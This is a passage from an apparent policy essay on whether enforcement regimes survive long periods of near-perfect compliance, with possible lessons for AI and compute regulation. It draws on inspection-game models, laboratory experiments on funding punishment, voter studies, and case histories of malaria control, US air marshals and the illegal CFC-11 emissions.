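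In the original example, an inspection rate of 10% leaves actors indifferent between violating and complying. At 10.1%, a violator expects 10 − 0.101 × 100 = −0.1, so everyone complies. The inspector inspects only slightly more often than before, but violations fall from 1% to zero. If gains vary, the promised rate has to be high enough to deter the actor who gains most. Deterring an actor who gains 50 requires a rate of just over 50%, and even inspecting every time would not deter one who gains 200.

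Commitment can also save money. Suppose each undiscovered violation costs the inspector 100 and an inspection prevents that loss. Without commitment, the inspector loses an average of 1 per actor, whether it pays 1 to inspect or skips the inspection and takes a 1% chance of losing 100. With commitment, the average loss is 0.101.

This saving depends on the inspector preferring compliance to a successful catch. Von Stengel assumes this, reasoning that even a caught violation is a failure of the inspection regime. The inspector in Rauhut and Junker's table has the opposite preference, and is better off by 99 when there is a violator to catch. Such an inspector would not want to commit, because full compliance means paying for inspections and never earning a reward. A bounty for each catch therefore raises r but gives the inspector a reason to leave some violators undeterred. Andreozzi (2004),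 in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, similarly finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase violations in a game where the inspector moves first.

Even an inspector who wants full compliance will be tempted to stop inspecting once everyone complies, because inspections then find nothing and cancelling the next one does no harm as long as actors believe it will take place. Tsebelis argues that police can't keep patrolling more often than the equilibrium rate, because the public stops violating and the police then want to cut back. Von Stengel's inspector faces the same temptation but is bound by a promise to keep inspecting, whereas nothing binds Tsebelis's police.

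Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or some other device to select inspections with a verifiable probability. This would stop an inspector from quietly skipping visits, but a legislature could still cut the inspector's budget, so the promise to inspect also has to bind whoever pays for the inspections.

A limited budget creates another weakness. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the actor can count them. The inspector's commitment keeps the actor compliant only while inspections remain. If an agency has one inspection a year and uses it in March, a company that knows this can break the rules for the rest of the year without being inspected. The agency could hide how many inspections it has left, but that would make it harder for outsiders to check that it is keeping its promise.

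An inspector who foresees that violations will return if inspections stop has a reason to continue, so foresight might partly replace a binding promise to inspect. But it does not guarantee fewer violations. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2008) models one long-lived police officer facing a large population of short-sighted potential offenders, and finds that a forward-looking inspector might tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one.

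Commitment can also be a mistake. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) compares an agency that promises to investigate every pollution incident equally hard with one that waits to see how bad each incident is. The first will spend too much on minor spills, while the second can match its effort to the damage. Polluters who expect the second approach have a reason to keep their spills small.

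Leshem and Tabbach show that an agency does better to wait when sanctions are low enough, because a promise to investigate then deters few people. It does better to commit when the cost of raising the detection probability rises slowly. In that case, an agency that waits will cut enforcement sharply if offenders hold back a little, and offenders can exploit this. They suggest that their model helps explain why violence rose in Mexico after President Calderón committed the government to a crackdown on drug trafficking in 2006, though many other things could explain that rise.

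The case for waiting assumes that the agency can see the violation and that catching the offender undoes some of the harm, as when a thief returns stolen goods. Neither is true of a secret project to build a biological weapon. It also assumes that the agency cannot promise different responses to different violations. But a compute regulator could commit to a fixed rate of surprise inspections and still decide case by case how hard to pursue a company that has gone slightly over the limit.

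### Cycles of neglect and crackdown

The equilibrium rates say nothing about how the two sides reach them. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' main model, actors do not calculate anything. From time to time an actor meets another at random, compares results, and may copy the other if the other did better. If inspections never miss, the share of violators changes at a rate proportional to

s(1 − s)(g − c(g + p)).

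The last bracket is the expected profit from violating, since a caught violator loses the gain and pays the fine. The inspector watches the violation rate and always chooses the inspection rate that is best at that moment.

If nobody violates, there is nobody to copy, so the formula keeps violations at zero. But the inspector then has no reason to inspect, so the first actor to try a violation profits and others follow. Kolokoltsov and colleagues prove that zero violations is therefore unstable. Violations grow until the inspector's response makes them unprofitable, then settle at a steady rate above zero.

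Violations and enforcement settle only because the model assumes that each additional inspection costs more than the last. But an inspectorate may need trained staff, equipment and legal powers before its first visit, after which further visits are fairly cheap. Kolokoltsov and colleagues sketch what happens with costs of this kind when the inspector plans ahead but cares less about the future than the present. While violations are rare, each inspection is expensive on average, so the inspector hardly enforces the rule. Once violations are common, inspections are cheaper on average, and the inspector enforces the rule strictly. Violations and enforcement then swing back and forth instead of settling.

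In Rauhut and Junker's simulations, the violation rate also swung. When agents responded exactly to their past experience, the rate matched the prediction on average but moved far above and below it. A little randomness in their decisions made the swings shrink quickly. A large population probably contains enough careless and stubborn people to have the same effect, but 20 well-advised companies may not.

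Swings like these would bring violations in waves, and the inspectorate would have had the quiet years before each wave in which to shrink.

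## Does a low violation rate keep itself low?

In an inspection game, years with few violations weaken enforcement, because an inspector who finds nothing has less reason to look. But having fewer violations can also make each violator more likely to be punished. An enforcer who can punish 20 violators a year will punish all of them if there are 20, but only a fifth if there are 100. Kleiman and Kilmer build on this effect, which is probably the best reason to expect a low violation rate to stay low.

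### Two people and one punishment

Kleiman illustrates the argument in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a blog post about their paper. Al and Bob have to obey the same rule. Obeying it costs each man $10, and the penalty for breaking it is $15. Both are indifferent to risk and have no qualms about breaking the rule. The enforcer sees every violation but can punish only one per round, so if both men break the rule, each has a 50% chance of being punished. Each cell below gives Al's expected cost, then Bob's.

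| | Bob complies | Bob violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Al complies** | $10, $10 | $10, $15 |
| **Al violates** | $15, $10 | $7.50, $7.50 |

Each man wants to do whatever the other does. If Al expects Bob to comply, he complies too, because a lone violator pays $15 for certain. If he expects Bob to violate, he would rather violate too, because his expected fine is only $7.50. Kleiman compares the two outcomes to a classroom, where the same teacher and children could settle into either good behavior or disorder. When the children are well behaved, the teacher has time to deal with the one who throws a spitball, and the others learn from it. When they are unruly, she is busy breaking up a fight and the spitball goes unpunished.

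Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, writes that offenders, like prey animals, find safety in numbers. Once violations exceed enforcement capacity, each violator's risk of punishment falls, which encourages more violations and lowers the risk further. This process, called *enforcement swamping*, also works in reverse when violations fall.

If the enforcer could punish two people per round, both Al and Bob would comply and there would be nobody to punish.

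Full compliance lasts only if the first violator can't count on others to join in. In Kleiman's version, Al moves first and knows that Bob will copy him, so Al violates, Bob follows, and the enforcer punishes only one of them. A company that cheats in secret can't expect others to follow, but a government that openly leaves a treaty might.

An enforcer can get out of the bad outcome without extra capacity by announcing whom it will punish first. If Al knows that he will be punished when both violate, he complies. Bob would then be punished as the only violator, so he complies too. With a larger population, the enforcer can concentrate on one group until it complies, then use the freed capacity on the next. Kleiman and Kilmer call this *dynamic concentration*. It depends on violators knowing about the threat, so Kleiman recommends warning them directly.

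He cites the probation programme HOPE and a drug crackdown in High Point that involved few arrests as evidence that this is feasible. Both dealt with people the authorities could already identify, and identifying violators is much harder when they might be anyone with a laptop. Dynamic concentration also takes time, and the groups targeted last can go on violating until the enforcer reaches them.

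### A hundred firms

Now suppose that 100 firms face the same costs as Al and Bob. (The numbers in this example are an illustration and are not Kleiman and Kilmer's.) The enforcer can punish K firms per round and picks them at random from the violators. If V firms violate, and V is larger than K, each violator pays an average of 15K/V dollars. Firms look at what happened to violators in the previous round, and they violate if the average penalty was less than the $10 it costs to comply. That happens when

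V > 1.5K.

| Enforcement capacity (K) | Largest shock that dies out | Violators needed to tip the system | Average penalty once all 100 violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 31 | $3.00 |
| 10 | 15 | 16 | $1.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | $0.30 |

With K = 20, the system can recover from a large shock. Suppose 30 firms misread a new rule and violate it in the same round. The enforcer punishes 20 of them, so the average penalty is $10, which makes violating no better than complying. No other firm joins in, and the 30 go back to complying. If 31 firms had violated the rule, the average penalty would have been $9.68, and the other 69 would have started violating it too.

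In a normal year nobody violates, and the capacity to punish 20 firms looks like waste. If the legislature cuts K to 2, violations stay at zero at first, because a single violator still faces certain punishment. Nobody can tell from the violation count that the system has lost most of its margin, but four violators are now enough to tip it into widespread violation. An agency that loses a fifth of its capacity every year goes from 20 to about 2 in ten years.

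Bad luck alone could then be enough. If each firm has an independent 1% chance of violating by mistake in any year, the chance of four or more doing so in the same year is 1.8%. The chance of this happening at least once in 30 years is 43%. With K = 20, the chance that 31 firms make a mistake in the same year is practically zero. However, a shared cause, such as misleading official guidance, could still lead that many firms to violate by mistake.

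Restoring compliance is much harder than maintaining it. Once all 100 firms violate, the enforcer needs to punish 67 of them per round before firms do better by complying, which is more than three times the capacity that would have absorbed the original shock. Dynamic concentration needs less capacity, but with K = 2 and firms that respond only to what they have seen, it would bring two firms per round back into compliance and take 50 rounds.

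Stability therefore depends on whether the legislature protects enforcement capacity when the caseload falls. If it lets capacity shrink with the caseload, a low violation rate gradually destroys the enforcement capacity that keeps it low. There are political reasons to expect legislatures to cut enforcement budgets in years with few violations.

The example is too optimistic for a near-perfect-compliance regime in at least two ways. First, it counts a shock as harmless if the firms return to compliance afterwards. If each violation had an independent one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, a shock of 30 violations would have a 96% chance of causing at least one, and returning to compliance would not undo it.

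The example also assumes that the enforcer sees every violation without having to look for it, so that only punishment is limited. Many regulators have to inspect a firm to find out whether it is cheating. If an inspector visits 20 of the 100 firms at random, a violator has a 20% chance of a visit whether there is one violator or 50. The expected penalty is then $3, which is too low to deter even the first violator.

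Rarity helps the enforcer when leads are easy to get, such as a whistleblower's report or an unusual electricity bill, because investigators with only a few leads can follow each one further. Chatbot monitoring partly fits this description, since software flags suspicious conversations and reviewers' time is the scarce resource. Surprise visits to data centres fit it less well.

People who commit violations regardless of threats also reduce the margin. With K = 2, three of them leave the system one violation away from tipping.

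Low and high violation rates can also sustain themselves without any limit on enforcement capacity. *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* (McMillon, Simon and Morenoff, 2014) adapts models of infectious disease. People take up crime partly through contact with those already involved, so below a certain threshold each offender recruits too few others to keep crime going. Crime disappears completely only in versions where contact is the only route into it, an assumption McMillon and colleagues call unrealistic. When some people start on their own, the better state has a low crime rate instead of none. McMillon and colleagues had not yet fitted the models to data.

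### What firms learn from missed inspections

The 100 firms know how many violators the enforcer can punish, but real firms have to guess. One clue is whether an inspector ever turns up. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that is unsure which of two types of inspector it faces. A constrained inspector lacks resources and audits only occasionally. A functioning inspector can choose low or high effort, and high effort makes an audit more likely but never certain. The inspector's type never changes. After each period, the firm knows whether an audit took place.

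A constrained inspector misses more audits than a functioning one, so each missed audit makes the firm more confident that its inspector is constrained. In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits in 2% of periods, and a functioning one in 20% or 80%, depending on effort. The firm initially considers both kinds equally likely. It gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one, and an audit detects a violation 90% of the time. If the firm cared only about the current period, it would comply whenever it thought the chance of an audit was above 22%.

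The table works through these numbers for a firm that assumes any functioning inspector is making the maximum effort.

| What the firm has seen | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Expected chance of an audit next period |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 41% |
| One missed audit | 83% | 15% |
| Two missed audits | 96% | 5% |
| Two missed audits, then a clean one | 38% | 51% |

After a single missed audit, this firm would violate, even though a functioning inspector would be trying as hard as possible. Lukyanov calls this combination a *capacity trap*. The inspector is as capable as before and has good reason to work hard, because violations are now likely. But the firm no longer expects an audit, and the inspector's extra willingness doesn't change that until one takes place.

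A clean audit, meaning one that finds no violation, can reverse the process. It shows that the inspector can carry out audits and makes it more plausible that the firm is honest. In this model, an inspectorate therefore damages deterrence when it quietly skips visits. If it visits on schedule, it keeps its credibility with the firms it visits, even if it finds nothing for years.

Firms that care about the future keep complying for longer, because in the model a caught violator also loses all its future gains. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits still leads to the trap, however patient the players are, if several conditions hold. Most importantly, a functioning inspector must audit more often than a constrained one even when making little effort, since otherwise a missed audit might not suggest that the inspector is constrained. The constrained inspector's audit rate must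 also be too low to deter violations, the functioning inspector's high-effort rate must be high enough to deter them, and the firm must not already seem very likely to be honest.

The proof guarantees the trap only after a very long run of missed audits. The run must be 61 audits if players value the next period half as much as the current one, and 575, or 48 years of monthly audits, if they value it 90% as much. Lukyanov stresses that these figures are not forecasts, and the trap could begin much earlier. He also does not show that a firm and an inspector will inevitably reach it, since a clean audit or a detected violation can come first.

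In the model, making enforcement more even can keep a firm deterred after a missed audit. Suppose the constrained inspector's rate in the example rises from 2% to 12% and the functioning inspector's maximum falls from 80% to 70%. The firm's initial expectation is still 41%, but after one missed audit it falls to 27% instead of 15%, and 27% is enough to deter. For an AI regulator, this might mean guaranteeing a modest number of inspections even in its worst years and accepting fewer in its best ones.

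Firms can usually see the penalty for a violation, but they may not be able to see how often the regulator inspects others. A government might hope that a heavier fine will convince them that it is also trying harder to detect violations. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested this with 675 people in groups of three. In each group, one person could take about €9 that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another paid for a detection probability between 25% and 85%. The potential taker knew the sanction but not the detection probability.

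When a participant had chosen the sanction, heavier sanctions came with more detection, but potential takers did not expect this. In those groups, their average estimate of the detection probability was only about three percentage points higher for the heaviest sanction than for the lightest. Across the whole experiment, 34% of potential takers expected heavier sanctions to come with more detection, and 33% expected them to come with less. Rauhut and Junker's inspectors, by contrast, inspected less when punishments were heavier.

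Heavier sanctions still reduced taking, as in Becker's model, but not by making people think they were more likely to get caught. Each group played only once, so nobody could learn from experience. A regulated company would have more time and could learn that nobody was inspecting.

### Monitors with nothing to catch

*Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) studies a monitor who, unlike Lukyanov's inspector, doesn't know how capable she is. She has to keep investing in her skills to stay able to detect cheating, and she earns a reward only when she catches someone.

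While a monitor's reputation is good, the person she monitors does not cheat. With no cheating to catch, she stops investing in her skills, and they begin to lapse. Both of them understand this, so her reputation falls, and eventually the other person starts to cheat. She now has a reason to invest again, but each further period without a catch makes both of them doubt her ability, and in the end she gives up. She could have prevented cheating forever by investing throughout, but that would not have been worthwhile for her.

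The first stage of this decline requires no violations. If an idle monitor's skills lapse at a rate of 10% a year, people who were 90% sure of her ability will be only about 45% sure after seven years, even though nobody has tested her. This directly challenges the idea that low violation rates sustain themselves. But the objection depends on the monitor caring only about catching violations, and many inspectors take some pride in their competence.

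Marinovic and Szydlowski find that replacing monitors after a fixed term reduces cheating. Cheaters benefit partly because a monitor who fails to notice the cheating becomes discouraged, and they lose that benefit if she leaves before this happens.

Other monitors keep inspecting during quiet periods because restarting would be expensive. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) adds a start-up cost to the inspection game, such as the cost of hiring specialists or building a laboratory. A regulator that has paid this cost is reluctant to stop inspecting, since it would have to pay again when violations returned. Firms know this, so when they hear about a conviction, they infer that the regulator is active and violate less often for a while. This effect is called *residual deterrence*. If no further convictions follow, firms gradually begin to suspect that the regulator has stopped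 inspecting, and violations return to their usual level.

Start-up costs therefore prolong the good periods, but they also raise the usual violation rate. Suppose an inspection costs 1, a conviction is worth 100 to the regulator, and the regulator values the next period 99% as much as the current one. The usual violation rate is 1% with no start-up cost, as in the simple inspection game, but about 3% with a start-up cost of 50, because violations have to be more common before starting to inspect is worthwhile.

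As in the basic game, deterrence is never perfect, because a regulator facing full compliance would stop inspecting. Deterrence also relies on convictions to remind firms that they can be punished, and a regime with almost no violations has almost no convictions to publicise.

This regulator cares about convictions. Dilmé and Garrett also consider one that cares only about reducing violations. It may inspect because it expects each conviction to deter violations for a while. But in another equilibrium, convictions deter nobody and it never inspects.

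A monitor's curiosity might do more to keep it vigilant. New York City used data to predict which buildings landlords had illegally divided into smaller flats. The share of inspections that found conditions bad enough to order people out rose from 13% to over 70%. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) uses this example to introduce the problem that such a monitor only gets data from the places it checks. If it stops checking somewhere that looks safe, it will not notice when the risk there returns.

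In this model, the monitor can't see when opportunities to break the rule arise or disappear, and it learns only from the violations it detects. A short-sighted monitor, which checks only when its current estimate of the risk is high enough to justify checking, does no better in the long run than one that ignores the data. A far-sighted monitor keeps checking at a reduced rate even when the risk looks low, because it values what it might learn. Potential violators know this, so they violate less. The monitor's interest in learning therefore partly replaces a binding commitment to inspect.

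This advantage disappears if potential violators can see the monitor's data, because they can then work out when the monitor is least worried and violate at those times. But in Lukyanov's model, deterrence depends on firms seeing that audits happen. The two results are compatible, because a compute regulator could announce how many inspections it carried out last year while keeping secret which companies it currently considers low-risk.

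### How long deterrence lasts after a crackdown

Police crackdowns provide most of the evidence on how quickly people notice that enforcement has weakened. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 of them in 1990. Fifteen appeared to deter offenders at first, but in most of the longer ones the effect soon began to fade, sometimes even though the police stayed or imposed more sanctions. Five studies had data from after the crackdown and found that some deterrence continued. In two of these, it lasted longer than the crackdown had. Dilmé and Garrett take their term for this effect, "residual deterrence", from Sherman's work. Sherman suggested short crackdowns that move from one target to another, so that the police benefit from the deterrence that remains after each one ends.

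One of his cases was a six-month campaign against parking violations and street crime in the Georgetown district of Washington. Arrests and fines rose a lot and crime fell modestly. At least a month after the campaign ended, residents still believed they were more likely to get caught.

In a later natural experiment, extra policing had little lasting effect on crime. After the bombings of July 2005, London's police moved officers into five central boroughs and paid for overtime. Draca, Machin and Witt calculate in *Panic on the Streets of London* (2008) that police hours there rose by about 34% relative to the rest of the city for six weeks, and that crime fell by 11%. The drop was in crimes such as theft and robbery, which visible patrols might be expected to deter, and not in burglary or vandalism. When the extra officers left, crime returned to its usual level and stayed close to it for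 the rest of the year.

Kleiman argues that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a permanent effect, but only if it pushes violations past the tipping point. London's crime rate was probably nowhere near one, so the study is only weak evidence against his model. It does show that potential offenders can adjust within weeks when the number of police on the streets visibly rises or falls.

Companies can adjust quickly too. In 2016 and 2017, teams from China's central government spent about a month at a time inspecting cities for pollution. During these visits, sulphur dioxide at coal power plants was 25% to 52% lower than at plants in cities still waiting for an inspection. On average, more than half of that improvement disappeared after the inspectors left.

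The evidence is mixed. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China* tracks monthly air quality across inspected cities. Sulphur dioxide was slightly higher in the first month after the inspectors left, but lower in each of the next four. Coarse particles followed the same pattern, but nitrogen dioxide and ozone were higher in all of the first four months. The inspections may have had some lasting benefits that measurements at coal plants alone would miss.

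These crackdowns all started with widespread violations and reduced them by half at most. They show how fast fear of inspectors fades, but not whether a regime with almost no violations can survive a period of weak enforcement. Compliance may also be unusually hard to sustain at coal plants, since a plant saves money as soon as it switches off its pollution controls. An AI developer that has built its training and security procedures around a rule might take longer to abandon them, unless it was racing a competitor.

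## Do societies keep paying for enforcement that finds almost nothing?

An enforcer's budget comes from people who benefit from the rule whether or not they help pay for it. Obeying a rule but leaving others to pay for enforcing it is called *second-order free riding*. (First-order free riding is breaking the rule itself.) A company does this if it never trains a dangerous model but lobbies against the fee that would fund inspections, and a country does it if it keeps to a treaty but sends the inspectorate no money. Neither does much harm while others pay, but everyone has the same reason to stop paying, and that reason looks stronger after a year in which inspectors find nothing.

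### Punishing in person and paying in advance

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, model two ways for a group to punish members who cheat on a joint project. Under *peer punishment*, members who see someone cheat punish that person themselves, at their own expense. Under *pool punishment*, before the project starts, members pay into a fund for punishing cheats, much as taxpayers pay for a police force.

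The model's main simulations draw groups of five from a population of 100. Each member can contribute 1 unit, which is tripled and split equally among the other four. If everyone contributes, each person ends up 2 units ahead. But nobody benefits from their own contribution, so a selfish person keeps it. Each peer-punisher in the group pays 0.7 to fine each cheat 0.7. A pool-punisher pays 0.7 in advance, whether or not anyone cheats.

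Peer punishment costs nothing when nobody cheats, so everyone keeps the full 2 units. People who would punish a cheat then earn the same and behave the same as people who never would. Members copy whoever earns more and copy at random when earnings are equal, so the share of punishers drifts up and down. Cheating saves 1 unit and brings an expected fine of 2.8 units times the share of punishers (four other members at 0.7 each), so it is profitable once that share drops below about 36%. Until somebody cheats, a population with 90% punishers behaves the same as one with 30%.

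Pool punishment is more expensive, since everyone earns 1.3 units instead of 2 even if the fund never has anyone to punish. But the group can see who hasn't paid into the fund before anyone has a chance to cheat, and the fund can fine those people as well as cheats. If it does, pool-punishers take over the population and stay in control. If it fines only cheats, pool-punishers prevail just a seventh of the time when theirs is the only kind of punishment available. When both kinds compete and nobody punishes non-payers, peer-punishers prevail about 95% of the time in a population of 100, but cooperation keeps breaking down and has to start again.

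Neither kind of punishment emerges in the model unless people can stay out of the project and earn a fixed amount elsewhere. If everyone has to take part, cheats win. This limits how far the model applies to catastrophes, because a country that stays out of a treaty can still be hit by a pandemic. The condition may matter less for a government that can create an inspectorate by law instead of waiting for one to evolve. Sigmund and colleagues also leave out the question of who monitors the enforcers, so their fund always punishes. An inspectorate that takes the money and stops inspecting would look the same from outside as one that still does its job.

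### Would people choose to punish non-payers?

In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) tested whether 125 biology students, in groups of five, would pay for enforcement. In each round, a student could take a safe €0.40 or join the game. Those who joined decided whether to pay a "tax" for a central authority, and then whether to put €0.50 into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.1 and shared it equally among the participants. One taxpayer was enough to create the authority, which imposed a €1 fine on anyone who put nothing in the pot. The tax was €0.50 for a lone taxpayer and fell to €0.14 each when all five paid.

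Under this lenient authority, everyone wants somebody else to pay the tax. Hilbe and colleagues calculate that selfish players would each pay it about 26% of the time, which would leave no authority in 23% of rounds. A strict authority cost slightly more and also imposed a €1 fine on anyone who had not paid the tax. Under the strict authority, the share of students who contributed to the pot rose from 61% to 97%, and average earnings from €0.63 to €0.86 a round.

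The students then chose which authority to have. Fifteen groups held a single majority vote that bound them for the last 15 rounds, and 12 chose the strict authority. In the other ten groups, each student chose again every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. In the first of these rounds, at least half the members chose the strict authority in only two groups, although all ten groups had earned more under it. Support for it grew from 20% in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five.

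Questionnaires suggested that students who rejected the strict authority hoped everyone would play fair, so that nobody would need to pay for punishment. Only one of the 25 groups chose the lenient authority and then cooperated for all 15 rounds without paying any tax.

The groups that voted for the strict authority are the closest laboratory match to a regime with few violations, and they kept paying. But they had committed themselves in advance, and nobody asked them after ten quiet rounds whether they wanted to continue. A legislature that votes on an inspectorate's budget every year also decides by majority, but it can change its decision, as the students who chose every round could. The experiment didn't test majority decisions that could be reversed.

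### Do voters reward prevention?

Elections give some idea of how legislators might decide. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each election. Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, or one extra vote for every $27,000.

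Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, gained no detectable votes. The 95% confidence interval reaches only about 15% of the effect of relief spending, so a lack of data does not seem to explain the result. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $7 of damage within one presidential term and $15 in total. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

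The difference may depend less on timing than on who gets the money. When Healy and Malhotra separated direct payments to individuals from relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, they found that only the direct payments won votes. This doesn't help an inspectorate, because its benefits go to everyone at once.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021, using quotas and weights instead of a random sample. In the survey, 69% said the government should prioritise disaster prevention, and 20% said relief. A majority chose prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. A follow-up survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, again found strong support. Ballot measures on disaster prevention have also passed about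 as often as other measures.

Both findings can be true. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy event, and rarely hear who paid for a levee that held. They also cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If so, an inspectorate lacks publicity more than it lacks public support. Both studies concern floods, storms and epidemics, which most voters have seen. Support for preventing a kind of disaster that has never happened could be weaker.

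### Four enforcement programmes

The four programmes below show what governments have done with budgets for enforcement that finds almost nothing. These programmes are well known because they visibly failed or succeeded, so counting the successes and failures among them would not show how often enforcement lasts. An inspectorate that shrank without consequences would probably not have made the list.

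| Programme | Who paid | Who outside it could detect a failure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria control | Often foreign donors, for a few years at a time | Clinics, where surveillance survived | Malaria returned in many places where control weakened |
| US air marshals | The federal government | Everyone, but only once a hijacking had begun | The force shrank twice and grew again after attacks |
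| Ban on the gas CFC-11 | Governments, with richer ones helping poorer ones | Atmospheric scientists on separate research budgets | Illegal emissions rose for several years, then fell |
| Nuclear safeguards | Member states, through compulsory contributions | Intelligence agencies and, at times, exiles | Inspections continued, but some secret programmes escaped them |

### Malaria control

Malaria programmes have often lost funding after they succeeded. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, searched the medical literature and found 75 cases, in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s, where malaria came back after control measures had suppressed it. Researchers had attributed 68 of these resurgences (91%) at least partly to a weakened control programme. Lack of money was the most common reason for the weakening, cited in more than half of the 68, and complacency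 or poor execution was cited in 32.

In Sri Lanka, spraying houses with insecticide cut malaria from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The programme then stopped spraying, as the World Health Organization (WHO) advised for places where transmission seemed to have ended. By 1969 there were 538,000 cases. In Thailand, a donor phased out its support for the malaria programme in 1970 because the programme had done so well. The share of blood tests that found malaria had fallen to 1.7% the year before, but it rose to 8% within six years.

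Other programmes lost their funding for reasons unrelated to their success. India had cut malaria to about 100,000 cases by 1965 with insecticide from the United States. When the American commitment to supply it ended, India could not make or buy enough itself, and cases reached 6 million in 1976. In one part of western Kenya, the local government inherited a spraying programme that cost as much as the district's whole health budget, and cancelled it.

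The 91% figure is the share of resurgences that followed a weakened programme, but the share of weakened programmes that led to a resurgence could be much lower. The evidence behind the figure is thin, because Cohen and colleagues judged that only 45 of the 273 claims they collected about causes came with a detailed argument or analysis. Weakened programmes were the cause given in 27 of those 45 (60%).

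Many countries kept malaria out. An earlier study listed 50 programmes that eliminated the disease, and Cohen and colleagues found later resurgences in only four of them. They count Taiwan among the programmes that lasted, even though its conditions suit malaria and it relied on donors. They also note that vaccination campaigns reach most children even in countries where the diseases they prevent have become rare. Such campaigns survive as routine spending, with budgets that don't depend on the number of cases each year.

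Budgets can also fall short while a disease is still widespread, as malaria was when WHO's *World malaria report 2025 partner briefing* put worldwide spending on it at $3.9 billion for 2024, against a target of $9.3 billion for 2025. The United States then terminated 86% of its aid agency's programmes in 2025, according to the commentary *African leaders and regional institutions*. Malaria trends have varied since. allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) reports that malaria has risen across southern Africa over the past two years, but allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) describes a fall of about a quarter in Malawi, which had handed out mosquito nets nationwide in 2024 and 2025.

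One recent lapse shows how quickly protection can disappear and return. On Bioko Island in Equatorial Guinea, slow negotiations with funders stopped house spraying for most of 2024. Galick, Hergott and colleagues (*Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island*, 2025) report 15,121 confirmed malaria cases that year, 41% more than the average for the previous three. They estimate that uninterrupted control would have prevented about a quarter of the year's cases (range 12% to 36%). A new hospital that opened that year may account for some of the rise. Spraying resumed in late September, and by the end of the year monthly cases were close to what they would have expected without the interruption.

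Bioko could recover because clinics kept counting cases and because a rise in malaria, though it harms many people, can be reversed the next year. A regime that exists to prevent a single catastrophe might have no chance to recover if it fails.

Malaria also can't anticipate budget cuts or be deterred by threats, as a strategic violator can. The record is therefore evidence about whether funding survives success, but not about how people respond when it doesn't. Without funding, malaria tends to return to the level that the local climate, mosquitoes and living conditions support. A group planning an attack could wait for a gap in enforcement and act in the first week, while companies might keep complying out of habit for years.

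### Air marshals

Hijackers are strategic, and the United States has repeatedly expanded and shrunk the force of armed officers who fly undercover to stop them. According to ProPublica's *History of the Federal Air Marshal Service*, the customs service set up a force of 1,784 in October 1970, after a wave of hijackings. The attacks continued, and critics called the marshals ineffective, as the magazine Time recounts. Airports then began to X-ray passengers' bags, and the force dwindled. It grew again to nearly 400 after Hezbollah hijacked a TWA flight in 1985, and shrank during the 1990s as hijackings in the United States became rarer. On 11 September 2001 there were 33 marshals, none of them on domestic flights. (The Los Angeles Times' *It’s time to ground America’s air marshals* (2015) gives a figure of 50.)

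The first cut had a good rationale. Screening every passenger could stop hijackers before they boarded, and it probably did more than placing a marshal on a small share of flights. The government's mistake was to rely on screening designed for earlier hijackers. The rules in 2001 allowed passengers to carry knives with blades under four inches, and airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers because earlier ones had usually wanted to land and negotiate.

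Keeping the force at 400 marshals would probably not have stopped the attacks either. Suppose airlines operate 20,000 flights a day and marshals work in pairs, with each pair covering two of those flights. Then 400 marshals cover 2% of flights, and the chance that at least one of four hijacked planes has a pair on board is about 8%. With 4,000 marshals, the chance is 59%. A larger force might also have deterred the hijackers, but they had less to fear from it than most hijackers would because they intended to die.

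After the September 11 attacks, the US government hired more than 4,000 air marshals. By 2015 the expanded programme had cost $9 billion, and the Los Angeles Times was calling for an end to it. Both increases after 1970 followed an attack, so the size of the force depended more on the last hijacking than on the risk of another. Hijackings are easy to see, but when none happen, it is unclear whether the reason is marshals, screening or a lack of people who want to hijack planes.

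### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, had an independent check that the air marshals lacked. By 2010, the treaty had phased out worldwide production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Governments report their own production, and their reports showed it had fallen almost to zero.

In 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas. In 2019, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked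 down on illegal production, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their average for 2008 to 2012.

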